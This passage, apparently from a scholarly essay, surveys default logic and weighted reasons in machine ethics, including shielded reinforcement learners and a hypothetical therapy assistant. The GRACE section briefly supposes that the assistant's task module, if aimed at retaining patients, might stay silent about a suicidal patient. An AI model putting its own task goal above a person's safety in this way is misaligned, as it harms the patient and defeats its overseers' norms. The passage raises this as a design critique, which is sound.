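The driver of a car that is about to crash has no time to reason at length, so it matters how much computation default norms require. Computer scientists classify problems by the effort they need in the worst case. A problem in the class NP may have very many candidate solutions, but a computer can check any one of them quickly. In the class Σ₂ᵖ, one level up, checking even one candidate can require solving a problem as hard as those in NP. The classes coNP and Π₂ᵖ are their counterparts for questions about all candidates.

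Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that reasoning in full propositional default logic belongs to the higher level, even if all the defaults are normal. Checking even one choice of defaults is hard, because a program has to find out what follows from arbitrary combinations of "and", "or" and "not". Answer set programs are simpler, because we can check a guessed set quickly by running the rules forward and comparing the result with the guess.

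| | Is B in at least one extension or answer set? (credulous) | Is B in all of them? (skeptical) |
|---|---|---|
| Full propositional default logic | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Answer set programs without "or" in conclusions | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

"Complete" means the problem is among the hardest in its class. If a program may conclude "A or B", as the general form of Ganascia's rules allows, the difficulty can rise to the higher level again. The table also covers only programs without variables. If a program has variables, a solver first has to replace each one with every individual it could stand for, which can make a short program very long.

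These are worst cases. Forty defaults allow over a trillion choices, but a good solver never checks most of them. Kayser and Nouioua were optimistic for similar reasons. Their stories involve few vehicles, and their program can stop as soon as it finds the basic anomaly. Their predicates also form layers, which should make it possible to tell early which defaults are blocked. If the program occasionally misses the cause of an accident, an insurer can ask a person instead.

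A machine that has to act by a deadline cannot safely rely on a default reasoner's interim conclusions. Whatever a classical proof has established remains established if the proof is interrupted, but a default reasoner that runs out of time may have concluded "tell the truth" without having reached the rule that makes the questioner undeserving.

Designers can avoid most of this by restricting how they write the rules. The four-line program is *stratified*, meaning that no conclusion in it depends on itself through a "not". A stratified program has exactly one answer set, which a computer can find quickly by working through the rules layer by layer. Ganascia mentions a condition of this kind as a way to guarantee that a system of ethical rules always leads to at least one decision. But a program with only one answer set can't represent a dilemma as a choice between two answer sets, so designers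 who need a quick answer have to settle the conflicts in advance.

In a small enough domain, designers could work out every answer beforehand and store them all in a table. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million situations, which is easy to store, but sixty give about a billion billion.

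## How can default norms guide an agent that learns?

Somebody has to write the norms, their exceptions and their ranking before a machine can look up its answers in a table or work them out when it needs them. One alternative is to start the machine with few or no norms and correct it whenever it does something wrong. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Kevin Baum and colleagues propose this for reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner tries actions in various situations and receives a numerical reward after each one. From this experience it develops a *policy*, a choice of action for every situation, that earns as much reward as possible over time.

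Baum and colleagues prefer to base the learner's rewards on the task alone and use default norms to limit which actions it may choose. They object to giving extra reward for good behavior because the designers would have to put a number on the moral quality of each action and weigh it against, say, the speed of a delivery. They also object that if people asked why the learner did something, the only answer would be that it expected a high total reward.

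### From facts to permitted moves

Their example is a small grid world. A robot has to carry a package from the northern shore to the southern shore across a narrow bridge. People wander about at random, and some of them fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the robot helps. If the robot steps onto a square of the bridge where somebody is standing, it pushes that person in. At each step it can move north, south, east or west, stand idle, or pull somebody out of the water from an adjacent square. Two defaults are enough for this world:

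δ₁: person on bridge → wait

δ₂: person drowning → rescue

"Rescue" is a type of action that usually takes several moves, so a program has to connect it with what the robot can do right now. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It reads off the morally relevant facts, such as "person drowning", which the environment supplies as labels, and puts them in W.
2. For each type of action that a triggered default calls for, it looks up which single moves could begin an action of that type.
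3. If some of the triggered defaults have no such move in common, it adds to W that the robot cannot do all those things.
4. It finds the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random.
5. It keeps only the moves that could begin everything the chosen scenario requires.

The learner then picks the remaining move with the highest expected reward. Researchers call such a filter a *shield* and normally use it to keep a learner out of physically unsafe states. The normative supervisor in the Pac-Man experiments was also a shield, but its designers fixed the rules in advance.

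The second step requires a list of possible first moves for every type of action in every state. Baum and colleagues assume that the designers supply this list, and they leave it to future work to have the agent learn it. The list also determines which duties conflict. In the paper's example, somebody is drowning, and somebody else is standing on the bridge between the robot and the water. Only a move south can begin the rescue, and waiting allows every move except south, so the duty to rescue conflicts with the duty to wait. But the drowning person may have a little time left. If the designers also listed standing idle as a possible first move of a rescue, the robot could wait for the bridge to clear and then go, and the duties would not conflict until time ran short.

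### One correction

Suppose the robot is in this situation and has both defaults but no ranking. The program finds two proper scenarios, draws {δ₁}, and removes "south" from the permitted moves. The robot stands idle. A *moral judge*, who may be a person or another program, then reports that the robot should have rescued somebody and gives the reason, that a person was drowning.

The program first checks whether it already has the default "person drowning → rescue". It does, so it adds nothing. It then ranks this default above every default in the scenario on which the robot acted, in this case δ₁.

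| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | δ₁, δ₂ | δ₁, δ₂ |
| Ranking | none | δ₁ < δ₂ |
| Facts in W | person on bridge, person drowning, not (wait and rescue) | the same |
| Proper scenarios | {δ₁} and {δ₂} | {δ₂} |
| Permitted moves | south, or everything except south, depending on the draw | south |

If the robot had only had δ₁, the same correction would have added δ₂ and ranked it above δ₁ in the same step. A robot with no defaults would have gained δ₂ but no ranking, since it had nothing to rank δ₂ above. The judge stays silent when the robot acts acceptably, so the robot learns its norms only from mistakes.

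With this ranking, the robot now pushes the person blocking its way on the bridge into the water in order to reach another person. Baum and colleagues find it intuitively convincing that the robot has good reasons for doing this. Others will think it worse to push somebody into deadly water than to fail to pull somebody out. The push does little lasting harm if there is time to save both people, but otherwise the robot has exchanged one death for another and caused the second one itself. The theory cannot take this difference into account, because the label "person drowning" is the same for one person as for two.

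The procedure would record the opposite verdict just as readily. Baum and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of justification. An action is *internally* justified if the reasons that the agent has favour it, and *externally* justified if the reasons that there really are favour it. A robot with a bad teacher could be internally justified in everything it does. (Whether a machine can have reasons at all is a further question.)

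### Corrections that mislead

The ranking step also ranks defaults that the judge did not comment on. Suppose the robot was also minding a small child that day, and a third default required it to stay within sight of the child. It could have done so during the rescue, so these two duties did not conflict. The correction nevertheless ranks rescuing above minding the child, because both δ₁ and the third default were in the chosen scenario. The next time the two duties do conflict, the robot will leave the child alone, even though nobody has compared them.

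Judges may also contradict one another. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent but postpone the problem. Under their definitions, such feedback could make the ranking of defaults circular. If the robot goes south after the correction above, and a second judge objects that it should have waited because somebody was on the bridge, the program adds δ₂ < δ₁ to the existing δ₁ < δ₂. The ranking is not supposed to be circular, but the published algorithm does not check for this.

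If we apply Horty's definitions anyway, each default defeats the other whenever both are triggered and the robot can't follow both. The only proper scenario is then the empty one, which requires nothing, so the shield permits every move. The robot may push the person off the bridge and carry on with its delivery past both of them. Further corrections about waiting or rescuing don't fix this, because the program ranks the right default only above the defaults in the chosen scenario, which is empty, and it never deletes a ranking.

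The algorithm randomly draws a new scenario at every step, so even before any correction the robot could keep switching between its duties, like the one that walked back and forth between the pond and the classroom. The algorithm also tests every subset of the defaults at every step, which is practical only for a small theory.

For a first implementation, Baum and colleagues plan to avoid inconsistent feedback by replacing the human judge with a program that has its own hand-written theory. The robot can then learn only norms that its designers have already written down. Such an experiment can show that the learning procedure works, but not that people can teach a machine norms they have not formalised.

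### A first trained agent

Lisa Dargasz built such an agent for her 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her version of the bridge world replaces the duty to wait with a duty not to push anybody off the bridge. She treats this duty as a *moral constraint*, which a shield can enforce by blocking moves that would violate it, and the duty to rescue as a *moral task*, which the robot has to complete.

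A filter on single moves is less suitable for tasks such as rescuing someone. If the designers list every move that could begin a rescue, including a roundabout one, the robot can keep making permitted moves and still take a long time to reach the person. Dargasz's design therefore lets a neural network learn rescuing as a separate skill, by deep reinforcement learning. The part of the program that reasons with defaults works out which duties apply and calls the component that can fulfil them, while the delivery waits.

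Dargasz also wrote software for building modified bridge worlds to test particular difficulties separately. A rule-based module played the judge. In these tests the agent learned from the module's corrections to derive the intended duties, and it behaved as those duties required. The tests included worlds with random events and one with more possible states. She also compared the agent with a popular rival method, which adjusts the rewards so that the highest-scoring policy is also the ethical one.

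Dargasz calls her results promising, but she describes the tests as initial and reports that they revealed limitations of the design and shortcomings in her implementation. They illustrate that a learner can acquire a small default theory and act on it. Because they used a simulated world, a handful of morally relevant facts and a program as the judge, we can learn little from them about human teachers or about situations the designers did not expect. Dargasz also suggests that a robot which pushes somebody off the bridge to save another person is, arguably, reasoning soundly, but the tests could show only that it had learned the ranking it was taught.

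### Norms with blanks to fill in

The bridge defaults concern one kind of place and two kinds of danger. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents of almost any design, including language models. Its proposal, GRACE, responds to what the paper calls the flattening problem, which is that most AI systems mix moral considerations and the pursuit of the task in one policy. One example is Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments and predicted people's judgments accurately but had systematic biases. Somebody who objects to such a bias has no particular rule to point to.

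GRACE therefore separates the two. A *moral module* contains the default theory and works out which types of action are permitted. A *decision-making module*, which contains the original agent, chooses a concrete action of a permitted type, and a third component blocks any action of another type. This separation helps locate the fault when somebody complains. The moral module can check the list of permitted types that it issued. If the list was wrong, the theory needs revision. Otherwise, the fault lies in one of the other two components.

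The defaults contain variables. The paper's running example is an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model (Jahn and colleagues say expressly that they are not recommending the hasty use of AI in therapy). It starts with two rules:

δ₁: X is private information → protect X

δ₂: the patient wishes X → follow X

with δ₁ < δ₂. To apply a rule, the module looks for something in the situation that can take the place of X. Jahn and colleagues call this *grounding* the rule. If a patient asks not to talk about her family, "not talking about the family" replaces X in δ₂. The module then applies Horty's definitions to the grounded defaults, which inherit the ranking of the rules they came from.

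The theory does not rank two instances of the same rule. If the patient says on Monday that she doesn't want to discuss her family, then asks on Friday for advice about her mother, the theory contains two conflicting wishes and no reason to prefer the later one. The self-driving car's choice between its occupant and a pedestrian raised the same problem.

### The therapy assistant

A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so δ₁ applies. He has not expressed a wish, so δ₂ does not. The only entry on the list is "protect the location", which rules out an effective call for help, and the assistant does nothing. An adviser objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds

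δ₃: harm X is foreseeable → report X

and ranks it above every default that was triggered in the case, which here means only δ₁.

The next message contains the same plan and a request not to intervene, so it triggers all three defaults. An effective report would reveal the location, so δ₃ defeats δ₁. The report would also go against the patient's wish, and the theory does not rank δ₂ against δ₃. The theory therefore has two proper scenarios, {δ₂} and {δ₃}, and the module lists both "follow the wish" and "report the danger" as permitted.

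This list no longer includes the duty to protect the patient's location. That makes sense if the assistant reports the danger. If it follows the patient's wish instead, it has no need to reveal where he is, but δ₃ is still triggered and so still defeats δ₁. An assistant that followed the wish could then give his location to an advertiser without breaking any norm the module had given it. The prohibition on taking the unattended bicycle was lost in the same way.

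A plain list also doesn't show whether the agent must do everything on it or may choose. In the example, the two entries are alternatives. But if a patient gives his address and asks not to talk about his family, the assistant should protect the address *and* avoid the topic. The list would again have two entries, and the paper's test requires an action to fit *some* permitted type. Taken literally, this test would let the assistant keep the address secret and ask about the patient's mother. The robot on the bridge avoids this problem because its shield keeps only the moves that fit everything in one scenario.

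### Who decides when the ranking does not?

The robot on the bridge settles unranked conflicts by a random draw. In GRACE, the decision-making module settles them. This is better than a random draw when someone's life is at stake, because the module can estimate how likely the patient is to hurt himself and whether a call would reach anyone in time.

But the module may also consider its own goal. In the example, it proposes reporting the danger because this best fits its goal of providing appropriate therapy. An assistant whose goal was to keep patients using the service might choose silence by the same reasoning. The separation therefore fails in the hardest cases, where the theory leaves a moral question open and the component that pursues the task decides it.

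The designers could prevent this by ranking δ₃ above δ₂ beforehand. An adviser could instead correct the assistant afterwards, but that may be too late for the patient. Any method of learning from corrections needs either a setting where mistakes do little harm, such as a simulation, or a starting theory that already covers the most serious dangers.

### Has the ought operator come back?

Jahn and colleagues describe the moral module's reasoning as based on deontic logic, and they say that one can see Horty's procedure as a model for such a logic. This sounds as if the ought operator had returned. It has not returned to the rules, however. The conclusion of δ₃ is "report X", with no O in front of it. Statements about what is permitted or justified appear only when the program interprets the result, as in Horty's own definition of O(Y). (The word "permitted" is a little misleading. After the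 first message, protecting the location is on the list of permitted types, but the assistant has to do it.)

Both designs still do part of what an ought operator would do, because they use one vocabulary for facts about the situation and another for types of action. A default's premise belongs to the first vocabulary and its conclusion to the second. On the bridge, the program also takes the robot's duties only from the conclusions of defaults, so it never follows that somebody ought to be drowning. The facts do not include reports such as "the robot is not carrying out a rescue", so the robot can't cancel a duty by neglecting it. The program cancels a duty only when the robot can't fulfil it. If no move could begin a rescue, the program adds "not rescue" to W, which blocks the default.

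Here a sentence's position after the arrow marks it as a duty, as the O did in the explicit encoding. As in other theories without the operator, a duty can't be the condition of another default unless it has a label, such as "neglected rescue".

Jahn and colleagues intend to describe types of action in a temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "never reveals X" or "eventually reports X". Guido Governatori warned, in a talk summarised in *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), that encoding legal norms in linear temporal logic gives paradoxical results. Either the logic can't express some normative features, or its conclusions contradict the law. This objection applies less to GRACE, which uses temporal logic to describe what an agent does and defaults to determine what it should do.

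### Learning from decided cases

The learning procedure on the bridge was inspired by a 2022 paper by Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty on acquiring normative knowledge piece by piece. They model this process on the common law, in which courts develop the law by deciding cases. Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, explains why this approach appeals to computer scientists. Hand-coded norms and norms learned from data each lack something desirable, such as scalability or transparency, and reasoning from precedent might combine the strengths of both. Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, suggests a robot childminder as an application.

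The legal idea is older than its use in machine ethics. *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (Horty, 2011) describes a system of precedent as one in which earlier decisions constrain later courts but leave them some freedom to respond to new circumstances. *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (Horty, 2015) argues that courts are better thought of as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons than as making rules and then amending them.

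In this model, a decided case consists of the facts, the outcome, and the court's reason for it. A reason is a set of facts that favours one of two outcomes. The decision shows that the court's reason, U, outweighs every reason V in the case for the opposite outcome, which we write as V < U. V also ranks below any larger set of facts that contains U and favours the same outcome, since adding support can't make a reason weaker. Later decisions must keep this ranking consistent, so that it never includes both V < U and U < V.

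Suppose a robot childminder has to decide whether a girl may play outside. Finished homework and a waiting friend count in favour, and rain and darkness count against. One afternoon she has finished her homework and it is raining. Her father lets her go out *because she has finished her homework*. From this the robot obtains

{rain} < {homework}

The next day she has finished her homework, a friend is waiting, and it is raining again. The robot has to let her go. The rain is the only possible reason to refuse, and refusing because of it would imply {homework} < {rain}, which contradicts her father's decision.

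On the third day she has finished her homework, but it is raining and also dark. The robot is not bound by the first decision, which did not compare homework with darkness. It asks her mother, who says no. What the robot learns from this depends on her reason:

- If she refuses because it is dark, the robot obtains {homework} < {dark}. If the girl's homework is again the only thing in favour, it must keep her in on a dry dark evening too.
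- If she refuses because it is both raining and dark, the robot obtains only {homework} < {rain, dark}, and a dry dark evening remains an open question.

Each parent decided a case that had come up, and the robot combined their decisions, so neither parent had to write down a whole theory of when children may play outside. Someone still had to list the relevant facts and say which side each one favours.

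This method is more careful than the learning procedure on the bridge. It compares the judge's reason with the opposing reasons in the case, so it would not have ranked rescuing above minding a child when the two did not conflict. It also includes the consistency check that the bridge procedure lacks. If the girl's mother wants to keep her in on the second day, she can't overrule her husband without pointing to something that was not present in his case, such as a thunderstorm.

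The constraint also has a drawback, because a poor early decision binds everyone who decides later. If the father was careless and the girl had a fever on the first day, the robot would learn that finished homework outweighs a fever. A family would just take the decision back, and a robot that learns from precedent needs a way to do the same. Logicians have also extended the model to sets of cases that already contradict one another, which a robot with two parents is likely to need.

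### Beyond the bridge

There is little evidence that such methods work outside small, artificial worlds. *Acting for the Right Reasons* presents the formal design but no experiments, and Dargasz tested hers only in bridge worlds. Jahn and colleagues work through the therapy assistant only on paper, as a hypothetical example. They also cite two proof-of-concept programs by Dargasz, one for reinforcement learners and one for language models, as evidence that the approach is feasible. A working program for language models would be a considerable advance on the bridge worlds, but a system that might have to deal with patients in danger should meet a higher standard than feasibility.

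The therapy example also assumes the most difficult part of such an application, which is recognising a message as private information, a wish or a sign of foreseeable harm. The defaults apply only after this step. People often hint at harmful plans without stating them, and if the assistant misses the hint, δ₃ is not triggered, however good the theory is.

Jahn and colleagues are developing a full implementation. They want to measure how much the moral module slows an agent down or makes it worse at its task, and how reliably the agent keeps to its norms in new situations. They also want to test whether real human overseers can teach it.

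A traffic code would be a harder test than a bridge with two duties. The Vienna research funder WWTF supports a project by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis that aims to translate large collections of norms, such as traffic codes, automatically into a form that machines can use and explain. It also aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as the childminder does. So far these are only aims. A trial with several human teachers would be especially informative for the methods that learn from correction, because two teachers will eventually disagree about the same case.

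## Can ranked defaults represent reasons that add up?

The robot on the bridge and the therapy assistant both store what they learn as a ranking of defaults. A ranking can record that one reason is stronger than another, but not by how much. This matters when several weak reasons oppose a strong one.

Suppose you have promised to help a neighbour paint her fence on Saturday. Your friend Anna is giving a concert that afternoon, and your friend Ben is having a party afterwards. If you paint, you will miss both. As defaults:

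δ₁: promise → paint

δ₂: concert → not paint

δ₃: party → not paint

You think the promise outweighs the concert alone and the party alone, so δ₂ < δ₁ and δ₃ < δ₁, but that the concert and the party together outweigh the promise. Horty's definitions don't let the two reasons combine in this way. A triggered default defeats any opposing default of lower priority, so δ₁ defeats both δ₂ and δ₃ in every scenario. The only proper scenario is {δ₁}, so you ought to paint. You would still have to paint if fifty friends were expecting you, as long as each alone mattered less than the promise.

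According to Joris Graff, in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023), Horty notes in *Reasons as Defaults* that his theory does not let reasons aggregate. Horty also concedes that one reason can gain strength only relative to another, because reasons in his theory are related "only through an ordinal ranking" and have no weights of their own.

### Writing down the combinations

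The designers can repair the example with a further default, ranked above δ₁:

δ₄: concert and party → not paint

The only proper scenario is now {δ₄}, so you ought not to paint. But n separate reasons on one side form 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more, which is 4 for three reasons, 1,013 for ten and 1,048,555 for twenty.

The designers will rarely need all of these, because they only have to enter the smallest combinations that outweigh the promise. If the concert and the party together are enough, δ₄ also covers the case in which a third friend is expecting you. There can still be many combinations to enter. If any ten of twenty reasons outweigh the promise, but no fewer do, there are 184,756. When the reasons are all alike, a single default can count them ("at least ten friends are expecting you → not paint"), but this doesn't help with different kinds of reasons, such as a concert,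 a sore back and a forecast of rain.

When each side has several reasons, someone also has to rank the combinations of reasons against one another. Graff considers Henry Prakken's method, which compares only the combinations present in the current situation. The designers would still have to supply rankings for every situation the machine might meet. Otherwise a human would have to supply one each time, and would then be making the decision instead of the machine.

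The robot childminder from the model of precedent already ranks combinations of reasons, since it can learn that rain and darkness together outweigh finished homework. In the same volume as Graff's paper, Federico Faroldi and Tudor Protopopescu extend a logic of reasons with a relation of strength between sets of reasons. Neither approach needs numbers, but both usually leave open how a combination ranks if nobody has compared it with anything.

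### Numeric default logic

Graff instead gives each reason a number and has the machine add the numbers. A *default graph* has one node for each proposition and one for each default. If a default leads from A to B, one connection runs from the node for A to the node for the default, and another runs from there to the node for B. Every node has a value, and every connection has a weight.

The designers or the machine's sensors supply the values of the nodes at the start of the graph. The others follow from two formulas:

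value of a proposition = g(the *sum* of each input's value × the weight of its connection)

value of a default = g(the *product* of each input's value × the weight of its connection)

Here g is an *activation function*, which the designers can choose separately for each node. For propositions, g is a sum, because reasons for and against an action add up. For defaults, g is a product, because the inputs include the default's premise and anything that strengthens or weakens the default, and Graff treats these influences as proportional.

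The program draws conclusions from each proposition's sum before applying g. If the sum is above a positive threshold, the proposition belongs to the extension, and if it is below a negative threshold, its negation does. The extension also contains whatever follows from these sentences by ordinary logic.

In the example, a fact has the value 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. The promise's connection to δ₁ has weight 3, and the concert's connection to δ₂ and the party's connection to δ₃ each have weight −2. All other connections have weight 1, g leaves the values of the three defaults unchanged, and the thresholds are 0.1 and −0.1.

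| Facts | Sum for painting | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| promise | 3 | paint |
| promise, concert | 3 − 2 = 1 | paint |
| promise, party | 3 − 2 = 1 | paint |
| promise, concert, party | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | do not paint |

Three weights replace the four defaults and their ranking. If a third friend invites you, the designers add one default with one weight.

Numbers also help with reasons that come in degrees. On the bridge, the label "person drowning" was the same whether one person or two were drowning. In a default graph, the value of "somebody may be harmed" can depend on how many people are in danger, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A theory without numbers would need a separate proposition for each band of probability and severity.

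### Reasons that change the weight of other reasons

Following the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, Graff distinguishes reasons for or against an action from three kinds of consideration that only affect other reasons. An *intensifier* makes a reason stronger, an *attenuator* makes it weaker, and a *disabler* removes it, as Horty's exclusions do. In a default graph all three work by multiplication.

Suppose Ben is giving a second party next week, which makes it less important to go to this one. The designers add an attenuator, a default whose premise is "second party" and which feeds into δ₃. Graff's activation function for attenuators is

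g(x) = 1 − tanh(x)

where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as x grows from 0. If there is no second party, x is 0 and the attenuator multiplies δ₃ by 1, which changes nothing. If there is one and its connection has the weight 0.69, the attenuator multiplies δ₃ by about 0.4. The party now counts −0.8 instead of −2, the sum is 3 − 2 − 0.8 = 0.2, and you ought to paint after all. A disabler multiplies by 0. If your neighbour releases you from the promise, δ₁ contributes nothing.

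Horty's theory can express something similar with a default that concludes δ₃ < δ₁. But this makes the party a weaker reason only in comparison with the promise. Graff thinks we usually mean more than this when we say a reason counts for more or less. If a friend's suffering counts for more because she is a friend, we don't have to list everything it now counts for more than.

### What the single extension leaves out

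Graff reports a proof, omitted from the paper for lack of space, that default graphs can reproduce the simple sentences and their negations in the extensions of a restricted class of Horty's theories. But a graph with fixed numbers always has exactly one extension, so a theory with two extensions needs a different set of numbers for each.

In Graff's own example, a self-driving car can either hit two pedestrians who have crossed on a red light or steer into a guardrail and injure its passenger. One default gives priority to the pedestrians because there are two of them. Another, which Graff does not ask readers to agree with, gives priority to the passenger because the pedestrians broke the rules. In Horty's theory, this produces two extensions until somebody ranks the two priorities. In the default graph, the first consideration reduces the passenger's weight from 1 to 0.8 and the second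 reduces the pedestrians' weight from 1 to 0.4, so the car does not steer and hits the pedestrians. Graff's choice of numbers settles the dilemma, and other numbers would have saved the pedestrians.

Sartre's student is also a problem for default graphs. If his country counts 5 for leaving and his mother counts 5 against, the sum is 0 and the graph contains no verdict. If his mother then catches a cold, adding 0.2 to her side, he ought to stay. Equal reasons in a default graph therefore cancel like equal forces, although Horty denied that reasons do this. Thresholds further from zero would stop the cold from deciding the matter, but they apply to the whole graph, so they would also suppress verdicts elsewhere.

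Graff also puts "ought" back into the sentences. The node in the car example stands for "the car *ought to* steer", not "the car steers". This is closer to the explicit encoding, though "ought" is only part of a sentence here and has no logic of its own. It also makes the negation of "the car ought to steer" ambiguous. Strictly, it means only that the car has no duty to steer, but Graff reads it as a recommendation not to.

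The present version also does not allow connections to form a loop, which rules out the most natural way to represent two mutually exclusive actions, such as holding the class and rescuing the child. Graff suggests recalculating the values repeatedly until they settle, but leaves this to future work. The framework has no straightforward way to represent contrary-to-duty norms either.

### Could a machine learn the numbers?

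A default graph looks much like an artificial neural network, which also computes the value of each node from weighted inputs. Programmers usually train such networks by *gradient descent*. They compare the network's output with the correct answer, work out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce it. *Backpropagation* is the standard way of calculating these adjustments, working backwards from the output.

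Graff suggests doing the same with moral judgments. People would judge various situations, and the program would adjust the weights until the graph matched their judgments. Every node would still stand for a readable proposition or default, unlike in an ordinary network.

One obstacle is the *step function*, which Graff uses as the activation function for propositions. It outputs 1 for any positive sum and 0 for any other. A slight change to a weight almost never changes the output, so gradient descent has no information about which way to adjust the weight. Partly for this reason, the 2023 paper calls training "an uncertain aspiration". Three years later, Graff devoted a chapter of the Utrecht doctoral dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons* to the subject, but its summary claims only to sketch a procedure by which a program could learn the values and reports no trained graph.

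### Weights from judged cases

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit also give reasons numerical weights that other considerations can increase, reduce or cancel. For each option, their program subtracts the total weight of the reasons against it from the total weight of the reasons for it. The options with the highest result are permissible and all others are forbidden.

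In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it, and your hungry niece is looking at it. Your mother then releases you from the promise, so the only remaining reason to eat the cake is your own pleasure, which has a weight of 2. The niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) favour giving it to her. She stole a toy earlier, which counts against giving it to her with a weight of 3, but her regret reduces this to 1. The total for giving her the cake is therefore 4, against 2 for eating it yourself, so you should give it to her.

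A *genetic algorithm* learns the weights. It starts with ten candidate lists of weights and scores each list by how many judged cases it gets right. It keeps the better lists, makes new ones by joining parts of two old ones, randomly changes some weights, and repeats this process for 100 generations. Because no step requires a gradient, the method works even when the output jumps suddenly.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested this on artificial cases. They generated a random network of considerations with known weights, computed the right answer for 500 cases, and used 200 of them for training. With 50 considerations, the learned weights gave the right answer in about 90% to 95% of the remaining cases, depending on the formula for combining weights. With 100 considerations, accuracy stayed above 80%. Accuracy was still above 90% when they replaced the correct answers in up to 40% of the training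 cases with random ones.

This robustness made them suspicious, so they gave every consideration the same weight and trained nothing. The program was still right in 62% to 73% of cases. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which considerations bear on which options, and human experts would have to supply that information. The program was 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with learned weights than with equal ones.

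The cases and the predictions both came from formulas that add up the reasons for each option, with no human judgments involved. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can find suitable weights if morality works by addition, but they don't test whether morality works that way.

### Weighing on two scales

Adding up reasons on a single scale makes heroism hard to describe. Suppose you can save a child from a fire, but only by getting badly burned. If the child's life outweighs your burns, you have to save the child, and if your burns weigh more, you are forbidden to. Yet many people think you may save the child but don't have to.

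*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a theory by the philosopher Chris Tucker in which reasons can add up. Each reason has two weights. Its *justifying* weight helps to make an option permissible, and its *requiring* weight helps to make the alternatives impermissible. An option is permissible compared with another if its total justifying weight is at least as great as the other's total requiring weight. To be permissible overall, it must pass this test against every alternative.

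In Tucker's example, avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight, while the child's life has 100 of each. Saving the child is permissible compared with standing by, because 100 is more than 0, and standing by is permissible compared with saving the child, because 500 is more than 100. Suppose you have also promised to meet a friend at a café. Going there would avoid the burns too, so it is also permissible compared with saving the child. But nothing justifies standing by when you could be keeping your promise, so you may save the child or go to the café, but you may not stand by.

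Two scales also allow for dilemmas. Suppose Sartre's student has reasons to leave and reasons to stay, each with a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 8. Neither option is permissible, because its justifying weight of 5 is less than the other's requiring weight of 8. Slightly strengthening the reasons to stay with his mother doesn't change this.

Yu and colleagues offer theorems but no experiments. They prove, for example, that at least one option is always permissible under three conditions: there are finitely many options, a reason for an option has the same weights whatever the alternative, and either every reason has equal justifying and requiring weight or every reason has more justifying than requiring weight. They also apply the method to a judge who must award custody of a child, but they describe the weights there as illustrative.

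### Reasons in company

All three proposals add weights, which can give the wrong result when reasons interact or overlap. Suppose you are deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home, but on a hot day the rain may be refreshing. A plain sum would still make a hot, wet day the worst for running. Reasons can also overlap. If Ben would mind your absence only because it upsets Anna, then counting both of them counts one disappointment twice. In "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), the philosopher Shelly Kagan criticised the general assumption that reasons add up.

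A default graph can accommodate some of this. Rain can attenuate the heat as a reason to stay at home, and heat can attenuate the rain. But an attenuator can only shrink a reason. If the combination is a positive reason to run, the designers need a further default for "hot and raining", just as Horty's theory needed δ₄. Any combination of reasons might interact in some such way, so in the worst case the designers are back to 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations. Numbers save work only to the extent that reasons contribute independently of one another. (Some philosophers hold that a reason can even change sides with the context, which would be harder still to accommodate.)

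Graff also argues on moral grounds that a machine needs aggregation. Otherwise, a duty that outweighs each of many harms would outweigh all of them together, and the machine would choose to cause major harms. This is a serious objection to Horty's ranking, but adding reasons up has a moral problem too. In the example of the promised class and the drowning child, suppose that saving the child counts 1,000 and each disappointed student counts 2. With 501 students, adding the weights means you ought to hold the class, and raising the child's weight only raises the number of students it takes. Horty's ranking avoids this result because a small reason stays small however many others there are like it. Graff's framework could avoid it too if the designers chose an activation function that capped the total contribution of the disappointments. They would then have to decide which harms to cap and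 at what level, and the logic doesn't help with those decisions.

### What the numbers cost

Designers who rank defaults have to decide whether a promise matters more than a concert, but to build a default graph they have to decide how much more, and few people could say. Judged cases narrow the answer down but don't settle it. If the concert and the party each have a weight of −1.6 instead of −2, all four verdicts about the fence stay the same. But suppose your neighbour has also baked a cake for the helpers, and this counts 0.5 in favour of painting. The sum is then −0.5 with the original weights, so you ought not to paint, but 0.3 with the new ones, so you ought to. Two programs that learned from the same cases could therefore agree on all of them and still disagree about a new one.

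The numbers also complicate the argument from parsimony, which was that one mechanism could serve for both facts and duties. In a default graph, the value of "somebody may be harmed" can partly express a probability, but Graff interprets the value of "the car ought to steer" as the degree to which steering is right, which isn't a probability. The same arithmetic connects the two values, but Graff leaves to moral philosophy the question of what justifies turning one kind of quantity into the other.

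Explanations suffer less than one might expect, at least in small graphs. A machine can still explain that you should skip the painting because the concert and the party together matter more than the promise. That is a better explanation than Horty's theory gives with δ₄, which treats "concert and party" as a third reason alongside the concert and the party. But if your neighbour asks why the two matter more together, the machine can only answer that their weights, 2 and 2, add up to more than the promise's 3.

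## Can everything morally relevant be written down as defaults?

A default theory, weighted or not, is a finite list of rules. *Moral particularists* doubt that any such list captures morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes the most extreme version as the view that there are no defensible moral principles and that a morally perfect person would not live by principles. More cautious particularists allow that there may be some principles but deny that good moral thinking depends on having them.

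### From holism to particularism

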